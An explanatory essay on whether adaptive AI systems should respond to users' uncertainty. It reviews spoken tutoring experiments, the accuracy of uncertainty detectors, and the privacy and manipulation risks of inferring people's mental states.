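# Should AI systems respond to their users' uncertainty, and what are the risks of inferring users' mental states?

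## What a machine might infer about the person it is helping

Adaptive systems are programs and machines that change their behaviour to suit the person using them. A tutoring program may offer a hint when a pupil seems lost, and a chatbot may soften its tone with someone who sounds upset. To do this, a system must estimate the person's *user state*, meaning their current confidence, knowledge, trust, attention or emotion. Whatever the system stores or computes about the person is its *user model*, which can be a table of facts written by an engineer or an implicit representation inside a neural network. Much of the research concerns *user uncertainty*, which is a person's lack of confidence about a fact, their own ability, or what they want. People who are unsure often welcome help, but they may also be easier to influence, and the signals that reveal their doubt can also reveal other things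 about them.

Suppose a home robot is helping an older woman with her morning medicines. Two pill bottles are on the table. She reaches for one, stops, looks at the other and says, "The white one, I think?"

The most modest inference is that she is unsure which bottle holds the morning tablets. But she may know that and be unable to remember whether she has already taken today's dose. Or she may be unsure whether she wants to take one of the white tablets, which make her dizzy. Each doubt calls for different help: reading out the label, checking a record of doses, or ringing the pharmacist. Her pause could also come from anxiety or be an early sign of cognitive decline. Her questioning tone could mean that she would swallow whatever the robot told her to. Several of these could be true at once, or none of them if she is only squinting at small print.

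### Being sure and being right

If the robot's camera can read the labels, the robot can check whether she is right, which it cannot tell from her hesitation. People's confidence fails to match their accuracy more often than one might expect. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, had twenty adults, mostly in their early twenties, complete sentences about Boston's public transport and sentences with gaps for rare words. The speakers chose an answer quickly, read the whole sentence aloud and rated their own certainty from 1 to 5. In 73% of the 600 utterances, the speaker felt certain and was right, or felt uncertain and was wrong. In the other 27%, the speaker was either sure and wrong, probably because of a misconception, or unsure and right, because of low confidence or a lucky guess.

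If the white bottle is the correct one, the woman in the kitchen needs only confirmation. A neighbour who opens the wrong bottle without hesitating is in more danger. A robot that watched only for hesitation would miss this mistake, and the neighbour would be unlikely to notice it either.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's confidence and accuracy over many answers, so it cannot be judged from one. Suppose the woman says she is 70% sure on each of twenty mornings. If she is right on fourteen of them, she is well calibrated at that level. If she is right on only ten, she is overconfident, and if she is right on eighteen, she is underconfident. A well-calibrated person can still be incompetent. Someone who cannot tell the bottles apart, says "fifty-fifty" each time and picks correctly half the time is perfectly calibrated but should not be choosing the pills.

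The same standard applies to the robot's estimates of her. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a design framework for human-shaped robots, says that inferences about people should be well calibrated as well as accurate. When the robot estimates a 70% chance that she is in doubt, she should be in doubt about 70% of the time.

The robot can also be uncertain about the pills themselves, perhaps because glare hides a label. Liu and colleagues describe a reasoning step about the robot's own knowledge, in which it weighs whether to proceed, slow down or ask for clarification. A robot that has read the label can settle her doubt, but otherwise it should say that it hasn't read it and suggest she ask the pharmacist. If it relies on her tentative answer to fill its own gap, and she then relies on its agreement, their two guesses can look like confirmation.

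Uncertainty is also distinct from emotion, though the boundary is unclear. For *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran design sessions with 26 American AI practitioners, using scenarios built on a list from psychology of seven kinds of mental state: intentions, beliefs, desires, emotions, knowledge, perspectives and the grasp of non-literal meaning such as sarcasm. The list separates knowledge and beliefs from emotions, which fits the ordinary observation that a person can be calm while unsure or frightened while certain. But Picard, in *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, counts confusion as an affective state alongside frustration, distress and joy. She has a point, since confusion does feel like something. The distinction is still worth keeping when choosing a response, because saying "Don't worry" to someone who can't identify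 a tablet may ease their anxiety without telling them what the tablet is.

### Sensing, inferring, adapting

The robot takes three steps between her pause and its reply. First, it senses signals, with the microphone picking up the silence and her rising pitch, and the camera her hand moving between bottles. Next, it infers a state, such as doubt about the bottle. Then it adapts, for instance by reading the label aloud. *Adaptation* here means any change in what a system says or does because of a user state that it has inferred or that the user has reported.

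*Know You Before You Speak (2026)* formally models this inference for chatbots. The system cannot observe the person's true internal state at a given turn, s\*ₜ, so it keeps an estimate, sₜ, inferred from the conversation so far and the latest utterance. A transition model describes how the state changes after the system acts. An observation model, p(oₜ | sₜ), gives the probability that a person in state sₜ produces the utterance oₜ. Inferring a state from an utterance means inverting the observation model, which is hard because many states can produce the same words.

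A hesitation can make doubt more likely than not and still leave cognitive decline improbable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the woman is in doubt about the bottles on 30 mornings in 100 and hesitates on 80% of those. Suppose she also hesitates on 20% of the other 70, from tiredness or poor light. She then hesitates 24 times from doubt and 14 times from other causes, so a hesitation indicates doubt 63% of the time. Now suppose that 50 in 1,000 women like her are in cognitive decline, and that 90% of those hesitate at this point, against 35% of the rest. About 378 women hesitate, of whom 45, or 12%, are in decline. The percentage is lower mainly because decline is much rarer than doubt.

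Each step raises its own ethical question, and for sensing the question is what a device may record in someone's kitchen. Wang and colleagues describe earlier smart-home research in which people disliked camera sensors even after being assured that the sensors only detected presence and stored no images. They objected to the sensing itself, before any system drew conclusions about their minds.

An inference about a user raises the questions of whether it is true and whether the machine should make it at all. A mistaken conclusion that the woman's memory is failing would wrong her, but even a correct one might expose something she has chosen not to tell her children.

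Adaptation raises the question of whose purpose the change serves. According to *You Are in Control of Your State (2026)*, a position paper in favour of systems that track user states, such systems find the moments when a person is most open to changing their behaviour, and could be used to extract engagement as well as to support the user's welfare. A robot that detects wavering could read out the label, or it could recommend a supplement from its manufacturer's shop. Greater accuracy would not prevent this, because a better estimate would also help the robot time its sales pitch. A remedy at one step also does not carry over to the next. A robot that deletes every recording within seconds partly addresses the worry about sensing, but it can still sell her the supplement.

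### How deep an inference goes

The inferences about the pill bottles differ in *depth*, meaning how far they go beyond the task. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Depth of inference | In the kitchen | What could confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in one answer | She is not sure that the white bottle is the right one | Asking her |
| Present emotion | She is anxious about making a mistake | Her own account, perhaps with her voice and face |
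| Lasting traits | Her memory is in decline | Observation over months and a clinical assessment |
| Vulnerabilities | When flustered, she does what she is told | Giving her an instruction and seeing whether she obeys |

Doubt about her memory or about what she wants is also shallow, as long as it concerns only this morning's tablet. The machine would be making a deeper inference if it went from "she has forgotten whether she took it" to "she forgets", which describes her in general. The last column shows that mistakes get harder to detect further down the table. A wrong guess about one answer comes to light within seconds, but a guess about how ready she is to obey is hard to test without exploiting that readiness a little.

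A system can move from one level of inference to the next largely by accumulating observations over time. Wang and colleagues separate passing states, such as hesitation over a purchase, from the long-term preferences that recommendation systems predict from past purchases and browsing. In practice, observations of passing states can feed into a long-term profile. The design in *Know You Before You Speak* pairs a short-term memory for the current session with a long-term memory for preferences, histories, goals and behavioural regularities. A system with both could turn ninety mornings of hesitation, each trivial on its own, into a record of decline without any new sensors.

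Deeper inferences are not necessarily worse for the person. Wang and colleagues cite a proposal that AI in elder care should grow from a tool into a coach and then an advocate as the user's cognitive abilities decline, which would require the system to know about the decline. Liu and colleagues suggest that predictions about people should be relevant to the task, serving safety, efficiency, workload or social comfort, and should not be speculation for its own sake. That standard rules out a personality profile in the pill case but leaves open whether the robot should make inferences about her memory, which affects how she manages her medicines. Even inferring her readiness to obey could help her, since a careful designer might want the robot to speak more tentatively to someone who will follow any instruction, though a salesman could use the same information to pressure her.

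### Asking instead of inferring

The robot could skip most of this and ask, "Would you like me to read you the label?" A person *discloses* a state by reporting it, while a system *infers* one from voice, face, wording or behaviour. Inference is appealing because nobody has to stop and answer questions. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) describe a general shift from questionnaires towards inference, with language models now estimating from text alone whether someone is engaged or comfortable. But when they had models score call-centre conversations repeatedly, only 31 of 213 measures met their criteria for reliability.

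Part of the difficulty is that people do not always sound the way they feel. Pon-Barry and Shieber also had five listeners rate how certain each speaker sounded, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the speakers' own. The listeners' average was more than one point above the speaker's rating on 41% of utterances and more than one point below it on 8%. Some speakers sounded like radio broadcasters while feeling quite unsure, and others sounded meek while feeling certain. These were young adults reading sentences aloud, so the figures may not carry over to older people talking at home. Still, a system trained on listeners' judgements would learn how certain people sound, which is only loosely related to how certain they would say they are.

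Asking users is not fully reliable either. Thomson and Mitrovic (2010), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS*, point out that students often over- or underestimate their knowledge, so a tutoring program that lets them freely edit its record of what they know ends up with an inaccurate record. One of the systems they review, a 1995 language tutor called Mr. Collins, both asked and inferred. It taught the placement of object pronouns in European Portuguese, and it recorded the learner's stated confidence alongside an estimate computed from the learner's performance, both on a four-point scale from "very sure" to "very unsure". When the two ratings differed by more than one point, the program opened a dialogue. The learner could revise their own rating, after looking at their last five attempts if they wished, or challenge the program's rating and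 answer a question to justify the challenge.

Using both stated confidence and performance looks better than relying on either alone, because high confidence with poor performance indicates a misconception that neither measure would reveal separately. Thomson and Mitrovic also repeat two rules that the tutoring researcher Self proposed in 1990: avoid guessing, and do not diagnose what you cannot treat. For the pill robot, the first rule favours asking a plain question. The second would rule out diagnosing cognitive decline unless someone was ready to act on the finding.

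Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, goes further and argues that robots need not read minds. He says people usually settle what a remark meant through what each of them does next, rather than by decoding one another's hidden states. "The white one, I think?" becomes a question if the robot answers it, and thinking aloud if the robot waits and she picks up the bottle. Jung accepts that inferring mental states has brought robotics major advances, but expects progress to level off if the field relies mainly on it. The pill case mostly supports him, since "this label says mornings" is a useful reply that requires inferring very little about her mind. His approach is less useful when a person hides a worry and gives the robot nothing to respond to.

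### From student models to language models

The oldest systems of this kind taught school subjects. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, name SCHOLAR, a 1970 program that exchanged questions and answers with students about South American geography, as the first intelligent tutoring program. VanLehn (1987), in *Student Modelling*, counted about twenty systems with a *student model*, the component that represents what the student currently knows. He compared building one to medical diagnosis, in which a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. The most common kind of student model was a list of what an expert knows, with the items the student lacked marked. Another kind added a library of known misconceptions, and VanLehn warned that a program might totally misdiagnose a student whose error was not in the library. By design, these models covered only what students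 knew or misunderstood. A program that tracked errors in subtraction, for example, used them to decide when to move on, when to offer advice and how to explain the material. Later tutoring experiments tested whether responding to a student's doubt also helps.

Picard (1997) brought emotion into the subject with *Affective Computing*, which proposed giving computers the ability to recognise and express emotions. She defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", so the field included influencing emotions from the start. She also devoted a chapter to ethical concerns and undesirable uses.

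Robotics borrowed the idea of a *theory of mind* from developmental psychology, where it means the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Jung describes Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2002) as the first systematic attempt to bring such developmental models into robotics. The hope was for robots that could react to people's emotional, attentional and cognitive states. But in a conference version from 2000, Scassellati reported that the initial systems for Cog, a humanoid torso with cameras for eyes, concentrated on telling animate from inanimate motion and working out where someone was looking.

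In all of these projects, someone chose a state and then built a component to estimate it. Large language models are different because a model trained on general text can produce such estimates even though nobody designed it to. Krzemińska and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cao and Kosinski in which ChatGPT-4, with no special training, rated the personalities of 226 public figures. Its ratings correlated with pooled human ratings at between 0.76 and 0.87. Agreement was stronger for the better-known figures, about whom the model had presumably seen more text, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would rate an ordinary user. Experiments can test whether such models also represent the user in their internal activity.

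Some researchers are deliberately trying to build systems that can infer users' mental states. *Mind2Dialogue (2026)* trains language models on simulated users, and its prompt gives the assistant a record of the user's current memories, thoughts and feelings. The prompt also reminds the assistant to look for an answer that would help the user, not one that merely caters to their preferences. The record is correct by construction because the user is simulated, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have to infer the same information from evidence as limited as a pause and five words.

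Two questions remain. The first is whether a system should respond to a person's uncertainty at all, when it could give everyone the same answer. The second is how it would affect the people who live with it if the equipment that detects doubt about a pill bottle can also detect fear, failing memory and readiness to obey.

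## The case for responding to a user's uncertainty

A system that gives everyone the same answer needs no microphone and makes no guesses about anyone's mind. The argument for doing more than that has four premises:

1. Good help depends on what a person knows and on how sure they are of it.
2. A correct but unsure answer can hide a gap in understanding, which a system that marks only for correctness will miss.
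3. A machine can detect the doubt well enough.
4. The machine has a response to doubt that helps.

If all four premises hold, a system meant to help should respond to doubt. The argument also assumes that the person wants this kind of help and that its side effects do not outweigh its benefits. That assumption is most likely to hold in tutoring, where researchers have also run controlled experiments. The third premise concerns the accuracy of detectors, and experimenters can temporarily avoid relying on it by having a hidden person detect the uncertainty instead.

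### Right answers from unsure students

Much of the evidence comes from ITSPOKE, a University of Pittsburgh program that teaches physics through spoken conversation. One of its questions is about the forces on a man after he lets go of his keys. Suppose one student says "gravity" flatly and another says "gravity?" in a rising voice. Both are right, so a tutor that checks only correctness would move on either way, even though the second student may have guessed.

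Forbes-Riley and Litman, in *Does Treating Student Uncertainty as a Learning Impasse Improve Learning*, call both wrong answers and unsure answers *learning impasses*, points where a student is stuck and so has an opportunity to learn. In their earlier recordings, about 15% of a student's answers were correct but unsure. The share of right and wrong answers did not significantly correlate with how much students learned. However, students who were more often wrong without sounding unsure learned less (a correlation of −0.40). Students who were more often right but unsure also tended to learn less, though that result was not statistically significant (−0.37, p = .07).

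These figures support the first premise better than the second. The stronger correlation concerns confident mistakes, which a system that looks for doubt cannot find. The weaker one could reflect a hidden gap, but students who find physics hard are probably both less sure and slower to learn, which would also explain it.

Litman and Forbes-Riley (2009) were later more specific about what a tutor needs to know. In *Spoken Tutorial Dialogue and the Feeling of Another's Knowing*, they measured how well the confidence that 81 students conveyed matched their correctness. They counted an answer as a match if the student was right and did not sound unsure, or was wrong and sounded unsure. The score is matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of answers, so it runs from −1 to 1. The average student scored 0.59, which means about 80% of answers matched.

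After controlling for what students knew beforehand, this score had a correlation of 0.42 with their final test results. The share of correct answers had a stronger correlation (0.52), but adding the matching score to a model that already included that share improved the prediction. How often a student sounded unsure did not predict the results by itself. A tutor that detected doubt without checking the answer would therefore be relying on the less useful of the two pieces of information.

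### A hidden human and a plain explanation

Even if unsure answers mark gaps in a student's understanding, a tutor may not be able to fill them, and it may not need to detect the doubt first. As Forbes-Riley and Litman recount, Pon-Barry and colleagues (2006) tested a spoken tutor that taught damage control on ships. When a student was unsure, the tutor referred back to something they had already discussed if the answer was wrong, and paraphrased the answer if it was right. Students learned significantly more when the tutor responded in these ways after every answer, but not when it did so only after detecting doubt. This result supports giving every student the fuller replies without trying to detect doubt.

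Forbes-Riley and Litman blamed the result on responses that lasted only one turn and on crude detection, which used only hedging phrases, "um"-like pauses and slow replies. Their first trial avoided both problems. It used a *Wizard of Oz* design, in which a hidden person does part of the program's work. The person listened to 60 students and told the program that every correct but unsure answer was wrong, so the program gave the further teaching it would normally give after a mistake. One control group received that teaching only after real mistakes. The other also received it after a random 15% of correct answers, to test whether extra tutoring alone helped.

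All three groups learned, and none learned significantly more than the others. Forbes-Riley and Litman thought the treatment, a single problem lasting 20 to 25 minutes, was too short. When students worked through a near-copy of the problem, answers that had been right but unsure were more likely to turn wrong if the program had not addressed the doubt the first time. This was the one hint of a benefit, but it is weak support because Forbes-Riley and Litman print its significance as "p < 1.0", presumably a slip for 0.1.

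The larger 2007 experiment, with 81 students and five problems, compared two ways of responding to students' uncertainty. According to the project's abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, the first was based on the idea that doubt and error are both impasses and should be treated the same way. The second came from studying how human tutors change their replies when a student is unsure.

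Drummond and Litman (2011) call these the simple and complex strategies in *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*. Under the simple strategy, a student who answered correctly but was unsure heard "That's right", then got the explanation or further questions that the program would have used after a wrong answer. The complex strategy varied both the feedback and the explanation depending on whether the student was right and whether they were sure. The other two groups were controls like those in the first trial.

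Only the students who received the simple strategy when they were uncertain learned more than the others. The difference between them and the group whose uncertainty the program ignored was highly significant (p = .001). The comparison with the random control group is more important, because those students also received extra explanations after some correct answers. Drummond and Litman report that the simple group outperformed them too, which suggests that the timing of the explanations mattered as well as the amount. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) believed their study, *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system*, was the first to show that responding to uncertainty as it arises can significantly improve learning from a computer tutor.

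Any explanation of why the complex strategy failed is a guess, because it changed several things at once. It named the student's doubt aloud, so an unsure student with a right answer might hear "you don't sound very certain, so let's recap". That may shift the student's attention from the physics to how they are coming across, and it would be irritating if they had felt sure. The complex strategy also gave a short version of the answer before the usual explanation, which may have left the student with less to work out. Copying human tutors also has a weakness, since a habit that good tutors share isn't necessarily what makes them good. With about twenty students in each group, some of the gap between the strategies could be luck.

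In *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus* (2009), Forbes-Riley and Litman report that students with less expertise learned best from one of the tutor's two uncertainty-adaptive versions but preferred the other. A company that tuned its tutor by satisfaction ratings could therefore have chosen the version that taught these students less.

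A further hidden-human experiment gave the largest figures in favour of responding. Its measure was *normalised learning gain*, the share of the possible improvement that a student achieves:

gain = (final score − starting score) / (100 − starting score)

*Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2012) compared a version of a tutoring system that responded to uncertainty with one that also responded to disengagement, meaning answers given with little effort or care. Students gained 65% with the first and 58% with the second, where a score rising from 50 to 75 counts as a 50% gain. The difference between the two was not significant, but both gains were well above the 38% gained by students who had used a version with neither kind of response.

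But the students behind the 38% figure came from the earlier experiment, so students were not randomly assigned to the versions being compared, and Forbes-Riley and Litman call the comparison tenuous. They also dropped one student with a negative gain from each of the two newer groups, which slightly raised those groups' averages. The 2007 result remains the better evidence, and it supports the fourth premise for one type of response, in one subject, with a person listening to the students.

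### Taking the human away

In 2008 the researchers had the program itself detect uncertainty in students' speech. They randomly assigned 72 students to the simple strategy, to no response to uncertainty, or to extra explanations given at random. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), in *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*, report that the adaptive version outperformed both controls, but the difference was significant only for a subset of students. D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, in *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of tutors that respond to emotion, describe the overall advantage as slight and not significant. Some of the Pittsburgh group's later papers say without qualification that the automated system improved learning, a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

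The group's explanation was that the program missed too much doubt and so gave too few explanations. Two findings fit this. Students who received a larger share of the intended responses did better, and performance improved significantly at the points where the program correctly recognised doubt and responded to it. The first finding is only a correlation, since students whose doubt is easy to hear may differ in other ways. Still, the group's explanation is plausible, and it means that the fourth premise depends on the third, because a response that works when a person detects the doubt may do little when a machine misses half of it.

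*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) describes the last of these experiments, which was also fully automated. One version of the system ignored both doubt and disengagement. Another responded to disengagement with a tip for getting back on track, plus a progress chart after a right answer or an easier question after a wrong one. A third did all this and also gave students who were correct but unsure the explanation meant for a wrong answer. The 67 students were split among the three versions, and the groups gained 46.6%, 51.4% and 53.2% respectively. The researchers had predicted this order, but the differences were not significant (p = .62).

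That is weaker evidence against responding to uncertainty than it may seem. Based on the published standard errors, the third version could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points worse than the first to 20 points better. Detecting a real difference of the size observed would have required close to 200 students in each group, and the groups had 22 or 23. The experiment also had no version that responded to uncertainty alone, so it could show only whether responding to both uncertainty and disengagement was better than responding to disengagement alone. There was no sign that it was.

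The results looked different once Litman and Forbes-Riley separated men from women:

| Version of the tutor | Men: average gain (number) | Women: average gain (number) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored both states | 38.7% (11) | 54.6% (11) |
| Responded to disengagement | 62.2% (10) | 40.6% (12) |
| Responded to disengagement and uncertainty | 58.8% (7) | 47.5% (16) |

The version's effect on learning differed significantly by gender (p = .02). Men learned more from the version that responded only to disengagement than from the one that ignored both states (p = .019). They also learned more from the version that responded to both states than from the one that ignored both, but that difference was not significant (p = .066). Women showed no significant differences between versions, and their highest average was in the group that got no adaptation. In the 2007 experiment, however, only women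 had benefited from a response to uncertainty.

These groups are too small to show that tutors should treat men and women differently. The last row has only seven men, so if one of them had gained 35 fewer points, the group's average would have fallen by five. The women's results are compatible with the full set of responses taking 25 points off their average or adding 10, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the responses had no effect on women.

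An interaction test is at least the right test, because it compares men and women directly. A significant result for men and none for women would not have shown that the two differ. Litman and Forbes-Riley had predicted that gender would matter, which makes the result more credible than one found by searching the data for patterns. But they had not predicted the direction, and they had analysed gender and expertise before. With five independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 is about 23%.

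Litman and Forbes-Riley reconcile the experiments by suggesting that women may benefit from responses to doubt and men from responses to disengagement. This explanation fits both sets of results, but they proposed it after seeing them. They add that gender might be a proxy for some other characteristic that a tutor could measure. A new trial with a few hundred students and a prediction recorded in advance could settle the question. Until then, the table is a reason to check whether a tutor that helps students on average harms some of them, but it doesn't justify building separate tutors for men and women.

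### Encouragement instead of explanation

ITSPOKE responded to doubt by teaching more physics. In *A Time for Emoting*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2010) tested a different response with AutoTutor, a program that teaches computer literacy, physics and scientific reasoning through conversation. They built a version that looked for boredom, confusion and frustration in students' conversation, posture and faces. An animated tutor then responded, with a face and tone of voice to match its message. It told confused students, for instance, that the material was confusing and that they would get it if they kept going.

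In the experiment, 84 learners each had two half-hour sessions with either this version or the ordinary one. D'Mello and colleagues report that the emotional version helped learners who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. For those who already knew a lot, it was less effective than the ordinary version in the first session. Describing the same results in 2012, Forbes-Riley and Litman wrote that the more expert learners never benefited.

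Perhaps a novice who has struggled for half an hour needs a reason to continue, while someone who knows the subject and has paused to think finds the sympathy distracting. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also covered three emotional states together, so it cannot show what the response to confusion contributed.

Another tutor in the same review had roughly the opposite pattern. GazeTutor tracked the eyes of 48 learners, told them to pay attention when they looked away, and repeated what they had missed. Learners with high scholastic aptitude gained substantially more with these prompts, and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse. The two studies don't contradict each other, because aptitude is different from prior knowledge and looking away is different from doubt. But they make it hard to believe that one response suits everyone in a given state. The fourth premise needs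 to include which response helps whom, and so far the evidence on that comes from single experiments.

### Whether to leave doubt alone

All this assumes that doubt should be resolved quickly, but many educational theorists hold that people learn by working through confusion. If so, a tutor that steps in at the first "um" takes away the useful part of the exercise. Some evidence supports this view. In a 2004 study of AutoTutor that Forbes-Riley and Litman cite, Craig and colleagues found that students who showed more uncertainty learned more. ITSPOKE's students who were right but unsure showed the opposite tendency.

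Some tutors create confusion on purpose. D'Mello and colleagues describe a modified educational game in which two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, discuss a badly designed scientific study. In some conversations they contradict each other, and the learner has to say who is right. The idea is that a learner who cannot defer to either character must think about the flaw in the study.

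A recent classroom experiment tested the related worry that tutors help too much. *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?* (Reddig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an algebra tutor across nine sections of a technical college course. The first always showed every small step of each problem. The second removed steps as its estimate of the student's mastery rose. The third showed only a box for the final answer, with steps available on request. Students had better course outcomes with the second or third version than with the first.

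The best reply to the objection is that confusion helps only if the student resolves it. D'Mello and colleagues think the benefit probably comes from the mental work of resolving confusion rather than from the confusion itself. A tutor that accepts "gravity?" and proceeds to the next question makes it easy for the student to skip that work. On harder topics, ITSPOKE responded with a series of questions that led the student through the reasoning, so the student still had to think.

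This reply works, but it makes the tutor's task harder. Waiting is also a response to doubt, and the right one for a student who is making progress. To choose between waiting and explaining, the tutor must know whether the student is doubting productively or is stuck, and a single hesitant answer rarely shows which. The tutor would have to follow the student over several minutes, or ask.

Some doubt also fades with practice. In the automated 2008 experiment, students worked on a sixth problem that repeated the fifth with different vehicles. Drummond and Litman report that the share of unsure answers fell from about 20% to 10% across all groups. This is unsurprising, because the students had just heard the relevant physics, but it suggests that a second attempt can resolve some of the doubt a detector is meant to find. Reddig and colleagues' results point in a similar direction, since their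 two better versions relied on an estimate of what the student had mastered or on the student's own request, and neither had to detect doubt.

### Outside tutoring

The experiments had advantages that most uses of AI lack. ITSPOKE had the right answers, and everyone agreed that the aim was to learn physics. A test at the end showed whether an explanation had helped. The students had also volunteered, put on headsets and expected the program to assess what they said.

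The argument applies best to tasks that resemble a lesson. Litman and Forbes-Riley expect the match between confidence and correctness to matter in troubleshooting and in giving instructions, where one party knows more than the other. Suppose a caller is setting up a router and says, "The yellow cable, I think?" If yellow is correct and the support system has that information, it can confirm the answer and explain how to recognise the right socket. The woman with the two pill bottles is in a similar position if the robot has read the label. In both cases a short explanation takes little time and might prevent a mistake next time, though the benefit may differ in size from that found in physics lessons.

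The second premise applies less when people ask questions instead of answering them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle has not given an answer that could be correct but uncertain. The system might still detect hesitation, but uncertainty alone did not predict learning in Litman and Forbes-Riley's data.

Doubt about what one wants is even less like what the experiments studied. A person wondering whether to leave a job may be unsure because the decision is close, in which case the doubt is accurate and no explanation would settle it. A chatbot that treated the doubt as an impasse and tried to remove it could leave the person more confident but no better informed. It would also be hard to tell afterwards whether the chatbot had helped, because such decisions have no final test.

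The argument also depends on consent. A pupil expects a teacher to judge whether an answer is right and, to some extent, whether the pupil understands it, though that does not settle whether a machine may lawfully analyse the pupil's voice. A person who asks for directions or a recipe has not agreed to be judged in this way. Forbes-Riley, Litman and colleagues (2012), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of an Automatic User Disengagement Detector*, note that labels of people's feelings can be inaccurate when users mask what they feel. Masking is a source of error for someone building a tutor, but outside a lesson it may be a choice that the system ought to respect.

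Systems may be able to provide much of the benefit without inferring whether the user is unsure, as when the robot offers to read out the label or the algebra tutor supplies steps on request. A detector could still help people who are unsure but don't ask, either because they are embarrassed or because they don't know what to ask for. They have the most to gain from detection, though some of them stay quiet because they would rather the system didn't notice their uncertainty.

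## How accurately a machine can read a person's state

People who keep their doubts to themselves are also the hardest to read. A program that replaces the hidden human listener in the tutoring experiments can fail in three ways. It can give a wrong label, such as "unsure" for a confident student. It can give an unstable label, such as "frustrated" on one run and "calm" on the next for the same remark. Or there may be no correct answer, as when the program must choose between "angry" and "sad" for someone whose mood fits neither word. Better training data can reduce wrong labels and repeated runs can expose unstable ones, but neither helps when there is no correct answer.

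### From a pause to a label

A system that detects spoken doubt starts by measuring the voice. Pon-Barry and Shieber computed 20 measures of pitch, loudness and timing for each utterance and compared them with how certain the speaker sounded to five listeners. Silence was the best single clue. The more of it an utterance contained, the less certain the speaker sounded (a correlation of −0.64). Total length was nearly as good a clue (−0.59). Pitch was a weaker one. Average pitch had almost no relationship with perceived certainty (0.03), and a measure of how steeply the pitch moved had a modest one (0.28). When the woman in the kitchen says "The white one, I think?", a robot may learn more from the gap before her answer than from her rising tone.

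Words and context add to the evidence from a person's voice. ITSPOKE, the Pittsburgh physics tutor, combined measurements of the voice with the words its speech recogniser produced and information from the tutoring system. But none of these signals is specific to doubt. Litman, Friedberg and Forbes-Riley (2012), in *Prosodic cues to disengagement and uncertainty in physics tutorial dialogues*, tried to predict both disengagement and uncertainty from the same students' voices. A long pause could plausibly come from a student who is stuck or from one who has stopped trying.

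To build a detector from these signals, researchers first ask people to label recordings as certain or uncertain. A learning algorithm then searches for combinations of measurements that separate the labels. For ITSPOKE, Drummond and Litman used a decision tree, which applies a series of checks to the measurements (for instance, whether a pause exceeded some length) to reach a label. Finally, researchers test the detector on speakers who were not in the training data, since it could otherwise score well by learning individual habits. Pon-Barry and Shieber trained theirs on 19 speakers, tested it on the twentieth, and repeated this for every speaker.

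Their detector sorted utterances into certain, neutral and uncertain, and it matched the listeners' judgments 69% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 56% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75% when they also measured the voice separately around the word that the speaker had to choose. An automated tutor can use this method because the difficult part of its own question is known, which is usually not the case for a robot listening to ordinary conversation.

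These scores measure agreement with listeners, and the speakers' own ratings were harder to predict. Pon-Barry and Shieber counted a self-rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "certain". Voice alone predicted whether speakers rated themselves certain 66% of the time, against 52% for always choosing the more common category. When the algorithm was also given whether each answer was correct, it produced a rule that didn't use the voice at all. The rule classified speakers as certain if their answer was right and uncertain if it was wrong, and it was correct 72% of the time.

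That rule can never identify students who are right but unsure, the group ITSPOKE's extra explanations were meant for. Voice is not a reliable way to identify them either. Among the correct answers that listeners heard as uncertain, 54% came from speakers who had rated themselves certain. The cut-off exaggerates this a little, because it counts a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, as certain. Even so, a tutor that relied on how these answers sounded would have treated many people as unsure who would not have described themselves that way.

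### Human judges as the standard

A detector trained on human labels also inherits the judges' disagreements. Drummond and Litman report that one trained annotator supplied ITSPOKE's reference labels, and that this annotator and a second one had earlier reached a *kappa* of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

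If each judge marked 20% of a student's turns as uncertain, a kappa of 0.62 would mean that they agreed on about 88% of turns (0.68 + 0.62 × 0.32). The 0.68 is the agreement expected by chance, because judges marking at random would both choose "uncertain" on 4% of turns and both choose "certain" on 64%. Most of the 88% would come from turns on which neither judge heard doubt. The second judge would confirm only about 70% of the turns that the first marked as uncertain.

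Pon-Barry and Shieber's listeners, who had no training in annotation and used a five-point scale, had an average kappa of 0.45. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since finer scales give more room to disagree. Both suggest that a detector that matched one judge perfectly would reproduce that judge's habits as well as detect doubt. Averaging several judges' ratings removes some individual quirks but leaves any error the judges share, such as these listeners' general tendency to hear more confidence than the speakers felt.

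### When most alarms are false

A detector is at a disadvantage when the state it looks for is uncommon, as with cognitive decline in the pill example. Drummond and Litman tested ITSPOKE's detector on 5,305 turns from 53 students. The annotator had marked 20.21% of these turns as uncertain. The version with the most varied training had an *average recall* of 68.3%, which is the average of the percentage of uncertain turns it labeled correctly and the percentage of certain turns it labeled correctly.

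The published average does not show how the detector did on each kind of turn. Assume for the moment that it did equally well on both. Out of every 1,000 turns, about 202 are uncertain and 798 are certain:

- uncertain turns flagged correctly: 202 × 0.683 ≈ 138
- certain turns flagged by mistake: 798 × 0.317 ≈ 253
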